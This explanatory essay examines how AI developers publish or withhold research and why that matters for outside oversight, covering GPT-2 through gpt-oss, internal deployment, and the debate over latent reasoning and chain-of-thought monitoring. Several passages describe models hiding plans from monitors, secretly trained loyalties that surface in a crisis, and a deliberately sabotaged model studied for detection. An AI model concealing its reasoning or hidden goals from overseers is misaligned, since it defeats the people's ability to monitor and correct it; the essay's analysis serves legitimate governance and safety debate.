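# Why open science matters for AI oversight: published research and outside debate on AI development

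## What AI companies publish and what they keep inside

Open science means sharing methods, data, code and results so that others can check the work and build on it. Most academic AI research follows this practice, and through the 2010s the large company laboratories mostly did too. Today a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of the research that shapes how AI develops, and they publish only part of it. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. For several of the largest, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time.

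What AI companies publish matters for oversight, meaning the ability of outsiders to examine what a company does and to influence or constrain it. Some people argue that outsiders cannot oversee, or even sensibly debate, research they cannot read. Others reply that publication would mainly help competitors and people who want to misuse the technology. The argument gets confused when people treat openness as a single thing, because a company can publish a method without the model, a model without the method, or a model's results without either.

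### From experiment to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example of an idea that moved from research papers into companies' products. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model until its answers get high predicted scores.

Work like this begins as experiments on a company's own machines, and by default nobody outside the company hears about them. Sometimes researchers post informal notes. OpenAI runs a blog for alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). Its opening post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook and says it is for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

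From here on, "published research" means papers, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and technical reports that anyone can read and that explain a method or finding well enough for others to examine it. One example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that it trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Companies decide separately whether to release their code. InfoQ's *OpenAI Gym* (2016) pointed out that scientists struggle to reproduce a result when the paper relies on tools that only the original laboratory has. OpenAI partly addressed this problem that year by releasing the code for OpenAI Gym, a shared set of test environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots, in which researchers could compare their algorithms on equal terms.

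When OpenAI put RLHF into ChatGPT, it gave much less detail. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records one reported difference from InstructGPT: for ChatGPT, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the AI, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data. For GPT-4, the survey records six months of repeated alignment work and an additional reward signal for safety in the RLHF training. Outsiders could therefore learn that OpenAI used RLHF in its best product and partly how it had adapted RLHF for safety, but not the full training method.

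OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, the document a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be very long and still contain little about training methods (the algorithms, architectures and data recipes used to make a model).

A developer may also release the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, modify it and study its internals. But they cannot tell from the weights what text the model learned from or what its developer rewarded it for.

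OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but OpenAI has not published the full details of how it trained them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail. The larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its training took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The card describes the training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and says that OpenAI filtered out hazardous material. It says OpenAI taught the models to reason using techniques "similar" to those behind o3, a proprietary model whose training recipe is also unpublished. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry, which has separate fields for fourteen kinds of disclosure,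 links to the weights but leaves the fields for training data and training code empty.

The omission looks deliberate. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, quotes Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who explained that companies releasing models this way "minimize the IP leak" while still giving developers something useful. (Goldman also reports that OpenAI left out how the model routes each token among its specialised subnetworks. The card does describe that, so the real gap is in the data and training.)

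A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and a description of its training. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are an example, and researchers can study every stage of their development, starting with the data. They are not the strongest models, though. In Stanford HAI's chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and every other model shown scored above 91%.

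### Internal deployment and the people outside

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, which can begin long before public release or happen without one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as deployment in which only the organisation that developed the system can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system must be operational, which excludes tools that engineers are still building.

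The internal version can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If AI systems help build their successors, choices about internal use affect which products appear later, and when.

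After a public release, users complain, academics run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses, all of which produces evidence whether or not the company wants it. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but concede that there is no public evidence either way.

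Different outsiders need different information. Legislators need to know what AI systems can do, and what is coming, early enough to write laws about it. They don't need the details of a training algorithm if someone they trust can read them. Regulators need facts about particular companies. Kwon and Casper's list includes which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do and whether staff follow the stated safety protocols.

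Academics need the most technical detail, and often the model itself. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives the example of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed in 2018 that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. Without access to companies' systems, or the money to build comparable ones, academics are less able to work out why such biases arise. Rival firms want much the same detail to build better products, which is a large part of why companies hold it back. Journalists need documents they can check and experts free to explain them. The public mostly depends on these people, but also needs a plain account of what companies are building and what risks they have found.

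### From open publication to the GPT-4 report

Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, recalls that technology companies once attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. The recruiting worked. According to the Brookings figures, industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Universities got papers in return, including Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

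When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". But in an early email that OpenAI later released, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said publicly that it published most of its research but that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

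The first big test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

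OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delays gave them time to study each size before releasing a larger one. Under agreements with OpenAI, four outside research groups examined misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, but warned that their monitoring of public forums could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

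In the meantime, a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result, while students at Brown University had published their own replication. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer worked once OpenAI had described the model. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 but published enough of the method for students to reproduce it. With gpt-oss, it released the model without publishing enough of the method for others to do the same.

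With GPT-4, in March 2023, it held back both. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for giving no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It did publish test results, a system card and a finding about prediction. OpenAI had fitted a curve to small models,

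$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $C$ is the computing power spent on training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI scaled the graph so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see that the prediction worked and cannot see how much compute GPT-4 took.

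Researchers still tried to estimate the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) includes one estimate, a size that would have required about 28 trillion tokens of training text, twenty times the largest dataset reported until then. This is a very uncertain guess at a basic fact that OpenAI had disclosed for GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
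|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Public | General type only | Public |
| Training data | Described, not released | Broad sources only | Broad description only |
| Training method | Described in a paper | Named, with few details | "Similar" to o3's |
| Training code | Not released | Not released | Not released |
| Weights | Small version only; full model by November | Not released | Public |

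Google tightened its rules at about the same time. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relays a Washington Post report that the company would let its researchers publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in products. By early 2024, Albergotti reports, Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, while Meta still published its research and released model weights. The big companies kept publishing papers, but Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that these papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

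### Stronger models than the public can use

In 2026 outsiders could see some of what unreleased models can do, mainly through mathematics. In February OpenAI described running an internal model on ten research-level problems and shared the attempted proofs (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that at the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten longstanding problems, produced by its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates Astra's release to the week of 8 September, at least five weeks after OpenAI published those results.

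That same week OpenAI announced that another model, not yet public, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The solution took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Marchetti's *OpenAI Releases 722 Math Manuscripts From Hidden Model* (2026) reported that the company posted 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in October. OpenAI has since posted six papers, dated 4 December, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes the accompanying proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

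Anyone with the right software can check such a proof without trusting OpenAI, which makes these publications unusually good by the standards of open science. But they are about mathematics, so an AI researcher cannot learn from them how OpenAI trained the model, what else it can do or what the company uses it for internally. OpenAI is not the only company with such a model, as Axios also mentions an unreleased research version of an Anthropic model. Outsiders know about these models because their developers chose to announce the results, and they have no comparable way to count the models that developers have not mentioned.

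## The argument that outside debate depends on published research

AI companies settle many important questions while they are still doing research, long before they have anything to sell. Some people conclude that outsiders can't usefully debate AI development unless companies publish that research. Their argument has four premises:

1. Research choices fix the direction of AI development before any product exists.
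2. Products and test scores show outsiders the results of research, not where it is heading.
3. Outsiders cannot ask about work they do not know exists.
4. If companies do not publish, the only experts who know the latest research work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate.

The conclusion is that, without published research, outside debate about AI development is uninformed or comes too late.

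People who make this argument may be making stronger or weaker claims. The strongest is that outsiders cannot have the debate at all without published research. A weaker claim is that audits, leaks and confidential reports to regulators can also support the debate, but publication is the best means. The weakest is that publication is one help among several. The difference matters for policy because publication has drawbacks. If the debate were impossible without it, governments might have reason to force companies to publish even when the drawbacks are serious. If publication is one help among several, governments could reasonably choose another with fewer drawbacks.

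### A design that people cannot read

A company might be deciding whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read, and a legislator might be on a committee that is drafting an AI law.

Most current models do their hardest reasoning in writing. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so it writes an intermediate result on a "scratchpad" and uses it as input for the next step. These written steps are its chain of thought. Since they are mostly in ordinary language, a person or another AI system can read them and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task.

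A company could also let the model skip the writing. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines reasoning in latent space as reasoning through "internal continuous representations", which are long lists of numbers, instead of word by word. Let $h_t$ be the list of numbers that the model computes at step $t$, and $w_t$ the word it picks on the basis of those numbers. In simplified form, the two designs are

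$$\text{written: } h_t \to w_t \to h_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } h_t \to h_{t+1}.$$

The latent design leaves out $w_t$, which people can read. In return, the company gets a model that can hold several lines of reasoning at once in one list of numbers, whereas a written sentence usually commits the model to one. The method can also be more efficient, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes the trade as giving up readable reasoning for efficiency.

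Suppose the company tries the latent design on small models, likes the results, trains a large model, uses it internally and then sells it. The legislator could learn roughly this much at each stage:

| Stage | If the company publishes nothing | If the company publishes as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Academics have studied such designs | This company is testing one, with some evidence on how well monitoring works |
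| Decision to train a large model | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or a regulator asks | The decision, the reasons for it and the expected loss of readability |
| Internal deployment | Whatever the company volunteers | What staff have found in using and monitoring the model |
| Public release | Price, test scores, perhaps a suspiciously short scratchpad | The method as well, so academics can build and test a small version |

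The right-hand column applies only if the company publishes promptly. If its paper comes out a year after the product, the legislator learns about the decision no sooner than they would have by waiting for the product and guessing.

### Merton and Kitcher

The argument draws on a much older view of how science works. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists hold one another to. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership of findings. Scientists build on earlier work and owe their results to the community. In exchange they get recognition, but no right to control how others use the finding. Merton wrote that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm" and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist whom later writers admired for his discoveries but thought rather selfish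 for not publishing them.

Another norm is organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined a claim by logic and evidence. This is hard to do when the evidence is secret. Merton also thought that scientists commit little fraud because other experts can check their results, not because scientists are unusually honest. He expected more abuse where experts deal mainly with laypeople and their peers cannot check them. A company researcher is in much the same position when they rely on unpublished tests to assure the legislator that the new model is still easy to monitor.

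Merton's account is less useful for deciding whether a company has to publish. He saw that common ownership conflicts with treating technology as private property, and quoted an 1897 American court decision that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. An AI company can say that it is developing technology and never agreed to the norms of science. Merton's account is still a good reason to distrust scientific claims that nobody else can check.

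In "Organizing Inquiry" and the next chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks who should decide what scientists study. He rejects a simple majority vote because voters who know little about the options would neglect valuable research. He imagines instead a discussion among representatives of every point of view in society. Experts first explain what each line of research might achieve, and the representatives revise their wishes accordingly, forming what Kitcher calls "tutored" preferences. The representatives then explain these preferences to one another and try to agree on priorities. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its research agenda, moral limits and applications match what this discussion would have produced.

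The discussion is a standard for judging real institutions and does not have to take place. Kitcher thought that in many rich democracies, scientists and their "paymasters" set the agenda in practice. That describes a frontier developer quite well, although the scientists and paymasters now often work for the same company.

Other philosophers doubt the standard. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that it fails to guide action. The difficulty is that nobody knows what the imaginary discussion would conclude. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's arguments do not justify adopting the ideal. The argument for publication doesn't depend on most of this ideal, only on the point that people who don't know the options can't have considered preferences about them.

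A more relevant criticism comes from Brown's review of Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*. Brown points out that Kitcher seems content with rule by an elite if it reaches roughly the conclusions that the ideal discussion would. Brown thinks the philosopher John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would prefer that citizens take part, even if they reach different conclusions. A good confidential committee could decide about unreadable reasoning without anyone publishing anything if only the conclusions matter, but even a wise committee can't stand in for the public if taking part matters for its own sake. Kitcher also sets out an ideal of transparency, under which the public should understand how researchers reach their results well enough to trust them. That is harder when researchers keep their methods secret.

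### Are early choices hard to reverse?

Kitcher uses contraception to illustrate why early research choices might have lasting effects. Suppose that, before the contraceptive pill, men and women each wanted a pill for the other sex, and researchers listened mostly to the men. Work on the female pill would then get a head start. Even if both projects later received equal money, people could expect the female pill to have a lower combined burden of price and side effects. A woman who would have chosen the male pill if the burdens were equal may now sensibly choose the female one. Kitcher calls this a ratchet, and he concedes that the real history may have been different.

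Something similar could happen with unreadable reasoning. When the company begins, a model with readable reasoning may cost about the same as an equally capable one with latent, unreadable reasoning. After two years of work on the latent design, the readable one could cost more. A legislator who could once have asked for readable reasoning almost for free would then have to ask the company and its customers to pay the difference.

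"Fix" is too strong a word, though. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, says that AI companies enlarge their models, watch what emerges and adjust: "The trajectory is being discovered, not designed." If so, a legislator who read every paper a company wrote still couldn't say where AI will end up. Kim does think that choices not yet made will determine which of the possible directions AI takes. Public agencies set the research agenda for the early internet, but private companies built the foundations of modern AI, and Kim argues that governments thereby lost sight of where the technology is going.

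Kim also cites genetically modified crops as an example of governments doing well from the outside. When the crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to run competing research programmes. The legislator could likewise require that any model on the market reason in a form that monitors can check. That rule would not cover a model that the company uses only internally, and nobody would think of writing it until somebody knew that readable reasoning was at risk.

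The legislator therefore needs information early, before the costs diverge. Publication is one of several ways to provide it early, since a confidential notice to a regulator could arrive as early as a paper, and possibly earlier.

### Is using the product enough?

Some people reply that the companies are already transparent in the way that matters, because anyone can use their models. This argument has considerable merit. A legislator who spends a week working with a model will probably understand its abilities better than one who has read its test scores. Even the AI Futures Project, a group that wants nearly all frontier AI research made public, considers direct use perhaps the most important form of transparency.

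Testers can even learn something about a model's hidden reasoning by telling it to answer at once, with no scratchpad, and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. If a new model does far better at this than older ones, it is probably doing more of its reasoning without writing it out.

Outsiders would learn of a higher score only after release, and they wouldn't know the cause. A bigger network, better training data or a latent design could each raise the score. They also can't tell from today's product what the company has decided to build next, or whether it tried a more readable design and dropped it.

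Results do give some evidence of direction. A series of products shows a trend, and people have made decent forecasts by extending such trends. This works best for steady changes, such as rising scores, and worst for a switch to a new design, which is what the legislator needs to hear about. Outsiders therefore need something more than access to the product. Published research can help meet that need, but so might an auditor or a regulator with the power to demand documents.

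### Questions that nobody outside thinks to ask

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to close part of this gap by asking the companies. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works there, recalls in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. As a result, "there wasn't room to discover unknown unknowns". METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

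Outsiders such as METR could ask AI companies a precise question about unreadable reasoning, nicknamed "neuralese", because researchers, some of them at those companies, had already described the problem in public. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in July 2025 that models with latent reasoning "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". In METR's report, published in May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated that they did not use designs that let their models think in this way.

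This gives the legislator a valuable on-the-record statement from four leading developers. But it describes what the companies were doing when they answered, not what they were considering, and a company that later changes course may see no need to correct it.

The premise that outsiders cannot ask about work they don't know about is not strictly true. Academics come up with many of the same ideas independently, and had published work on latent reasoning by 2024. Employees also leak information. The premise does hold for ideas that outsiders have neither thought of themselves nor heard about from employees.

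Publication looks like the best way to find surprises of that sort. Readers of a full technical paper don't have to say in advance what they are looking for, and a thousand readers will look for different things. An auditor who works inside the company could also find surprises. Cotra hopes to push inside auditing much further, but she maintains that anything short of full openness would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems. Her experience at METR supports the value of having many readers. For months, only a small group there could see what the companies had sent. When METR could discuss it more widely, people raised many considerations that the small group had not.

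### Experts with nothing to gain

The claim that only company experts are informed is about access to information, since there are plenty of talented experts elsewhere for a legislator to call. Industry hires most new AI PhDs, but academia still took 20.0% of the American ones in 2022, as Pei and Huang (2025) report in *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*. A professor can be as able as anyone at the company and still not know that the company is giving up readable reasoning.

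If the committee held a hearing, the company's researchers would know best how well monitoring works on the new design, but their jobs depend on the company's success. Kitcher would not let them estimate the project's prospects in his imaginary discussion, because he disqualifies experts with a personal stake. In a footnote, he considers whether all the most competent people might have one. He calls this "an obvious possibility" in the real world but sets it aside because he can imagine experts with no stake, while the legislator has to find them.

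Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to speak up about each other, provided they can see the research. They are less reliable on rules for the whole industry, because those rules would bind their own employers too. The government could also hire its own experts and give them confidential access. They would be informed and independent, so the "only" in the premise is wrong. But officials would choose them and other scientists couldn't check their work, so the legislator would have to trust the officials' choice.

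In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher proposed that small representative groups of citizens learn from the inside how scientists had reached their findings, then report back to the public. He meant this mainly as a way to restore trust in science, but it would also let some outsiders examine a company's research without the company publishing all of it. He also thought that some answers should never be public, such as how to build a bomb of nuclear strength from ordinary ingredients. Private research worried him because companies obstruct the flow of information and people stop trusting safety studies from laboratories with a stake in the result.

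Publication is more independent than all of these because nobody chooses the readers. A critic whom neither the company nor the government would have invited can still find a mistake. This is probably the strongest argument that publication is the best means.

Published research still isn't enough by itself. Kitcher describes how supporters of the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to map human DNA, spoke to Congress mostly about medical breakthroughs. They did not explain that the immediate practical result would be many more genetic tests, often for conditions that doctors could do little about. Most of the scientists were more interested in basic biology. Congress heard a slanted account even though the project was not secret. Published research gives independent experts the means to correct such an account, but somebody has to do the work and legislators have to listen. Experts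 may also lack the equipment to check a result. Pei and Huang cite a survey of 1,600 scientists that found shortages of computing resources and research funding. A university that can read how a company trained its model may be unable to repeat the training.

### The AI Futures Project's version

The AI Futures Project made the argument most fully in modern times in July 2026, as part of Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate and slow frontier AI development. The project recommends total research transparency, meaning that the public could see nearly all frontier AI research at once while model weights stayed secret. Cotra calls this transparency the "beating heart" of the plan.

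The AI Futures Project argues that the main benefit of public research would be better decisions by governments and companies. Officials would have to judge which AI abilities are too dangerous to build and which designs to ban, but the technical experts with the latest information now work for the companies being regulated. If the research were public, anyone could write a risk analysis and anyone else could criticise it. The project also expects faster progress on safety. Only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research can now work with the newest models and evidence. Under the project's plan, anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on those models. This second benefit depends as much on access to the models as on reading about them, so papers alone would provide only part of it.

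The plan also addresses the risk that a company, or a government pressuring one, could secretly train a model to favour its interests. The model might behave normally until a crisis, so users would have little chance of noticing. The plan would leave a public record of the training, which investigators could search afterwards. This is a good argument for disclosing much more than published research usually does, because a company that planted a secret loyalty would leave it out of the paper. Outsiders would need the training records, or an auditor who had seen them.

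The AI Futures Project expects courts to benefit too. If a regulator banned the company's latent design and the company complained of bias, judges and voters could use the published research to check whether the ban was a reasonable response to the evidence. However, courts can often order a company to hand over documents in confidence, so judges don't strictly need publication. Voters can't do this, so without publication they have to take the court's word.

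The project argues that shared research would weaken companies' incentive to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to work on latent designs because a competitor might develop them first. If every company could see all the others' research, none would need to start this work as a precaution, and none could keep the advantage if it succeeded. This argument seems right, but it depends on every company being open at the same time. A company that published alone would give rivals its work without seeing theirs.

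### The Astra leak

Something close to the example happened in September 2026. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, calls the technique "recurrent depth". In such designs, the model runs its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its thinking between words.

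The news doesn't prove that OpenAI misled METR. The company's answer may have described only the models it had at the time. OpenAI may also not consider recurrent depth to be neuralese, since a model with this design can still write on a scratchpad.

Outsiders began arguing immediately. According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) attacked the technique and cited *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in support. Within days, Chivers (2026) had brought the story to general readers in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author of the 2025 paper, which had asked developers to report this kind of change.

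All this happened without a paper from OpenAI about Astra's design, so outside debate does not strictly require the company concerned to publish. But the debate did depend on earlier published research. Without the 2025 paper, few people outside the field would have known why "recurrent depth" might matter, and critics would have had no public commitment to hold OpenAI to.

Other published work could have made the debate better informed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, from August, describes an experiment on a deliberately sabotaged model with latent reasoning. By examining the model's internal numbers, the experimenter could detect bad reasoning even when the output looked fine. People may therefore be able to monitor reasoning they can't read. But *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), from October, cites a September post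 reporting that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. To judge which result applies to Astra, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI built and trained it.

OpenAI released Astra about a week after the leak, which gave legislators hardly enough time to arrange a hearing. The company must have chosen the design well before then. If it had published the choice, legislators could have had the same argument while the plan was still fairly easy to change.

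## The case for keeping research private, and the replies

If OpenAI had published Astra's design while the plan was still easy to change, the company would have informed its competitors as well as legislators. This is one of several reasons for keeping research private. The strength of each reason depends on what the company would publish.

Companies guard their training methods most closely. They also produce safety findings, which are results about how to make models behave well or catch them when they don't, and collect risk evidence, which is what tests and incidents reveal about a model's dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. For example, some models can reason internally without writing out their steps. The recipe for building such a model is a training method, a technique for reading its internal numbers is a safety finding, and a record of how often it hid a plan from its monitors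 is risk evidence.

### Misuse

A published method can help criminals as well as academics. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analyze what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication.

An attacker gains from a paper only if they can use the knowledge in it and would not have got it some other way. That depends on how easily attackers could discover the method themselves or learn it from one another, whether they can understand the paper, and how much more money and expertise they would need. Even research on defence can help them, because a description of a detector may show them how to get past it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the method but not to invent it. Who they are depends partly on what the company releases. Ideas are most useful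 to the very skilled, code to the less skilled, and weights to people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders may learn from the same paper that a threat exists, or get ideas for stopping it. How much this helps depends on whether they already knew, how many people start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to implement everywhere.

Software flaws do well on these tests because programmers can often fix them within weeks, and many programs then update themselves. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering does even worse, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

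Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks, because people misuse it to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. Automatic detection also has limits. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers found that the articles their detector missed were harder to detect from then on, unless they retrained it on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everybody's calls.

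Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every laboratory could say that. Instead, they ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. They also advise judging a line of research instead of a single paper. For example, some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to fix that.

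Shevlane and Dafoe limit their analysis to security, though. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, including civilian control of science, and they note that openness gives outsiders some of the information they need to hold laboratories accountable. Because of these benefits, a paper could make security slightly worse and still be worth publishing.

The danger also varies widely between methods. A criminal who reads how to train a frontier model still needs an enormous number of chips. But if a method improves an already trained model using little compute, people could apply it to open-weight models they have already downloaded, which nobody can recall.

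The best reply is that companies can withhold the hazardous part of their research and publish the rest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a review committee decide what to withhold, with a named outside reviewer for claims above a certain level. A public log would record which categories of material the committee withheld, who signed each decision and when they would reconsider it. Companies can also announce a hazard without explaining how to exploit it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

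Having a committee withhold dangerous findings works well for a virus recipe or a way around a particular safeguard. It works less well for general training methods, because their harmful and harmless uses may involve exactly the same algorithm, in which case the committee can't publish one without the other.

### Speed and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open. He thought more openness about code and science would do some good in the short term, because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it.

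His worries were about the long term. If every developer knows the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so they are closer together in the race to build very advanced AI. Bostrom gives a simple model that shows how this could happen. Suppose that building such an AI takes $k$ key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate $r$ per year. The chance that a group of $n$ researchers has all the ideas after $y$ years is

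$$P = \left(1 - e^{-rny}\right)^k.$$

Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in the time available, and a group of ten has about a 65% chance. If building the AI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the three ideas are public, the group is only about 6.5 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why publication helps whoever is behind.

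A close race is dangerous because the leader may need to pause to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines a finished system that needs another six months of safety work. A developer with a year's lead could take that time, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful developer overtake it. The leader has the same problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one will carry on without adequate safeguards.

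Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness. It would make a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it would let outside experts work on safety. He thought they might be especially useful there, because developers can fool themselves about whether a system is safe more easily than about whether it works. He reached no firm overall verdict, but he suggested that a developer could publish freely in the early years, when the information would spread anyway, and stop later. This is roughly what Sutskever proposed in his email to Musk. The drawback, as Bostrom says, is that a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not credibly promised to share anything.

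The computer scientist Emma Pierson has a related worry that research speeds up the arrival of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. If so, secrecy does little to solve the problem. Anyone who shares this worry has reason to want less of the research, and publication might help them find out which research to oppose.

The AI Futures Project answers the racing objection by extending its argument about unreadable reasoning to every kind of algorithm. It argues that a company gains little from a discovery if competitors can see it immediately.

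This is partly right. But a company would still have a head start because, as Bostrom points out, copying a method takes time and effort. It could also profit from owning something that the method makes more valuable. For example, the company with the most chips has good reason to look for better ways to use them, even if it must publish what it finds. The AI Futures Project's plan deals with this by having governments limit the pace of progress directly, with openness as a backup. A publication rule on its own would remove only part of the reward for racing.

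Secrecy doesn't keep the AI race safe either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. When developers work in secret, they also can't see whether their competitors are being careful.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people in a race react to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid better. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

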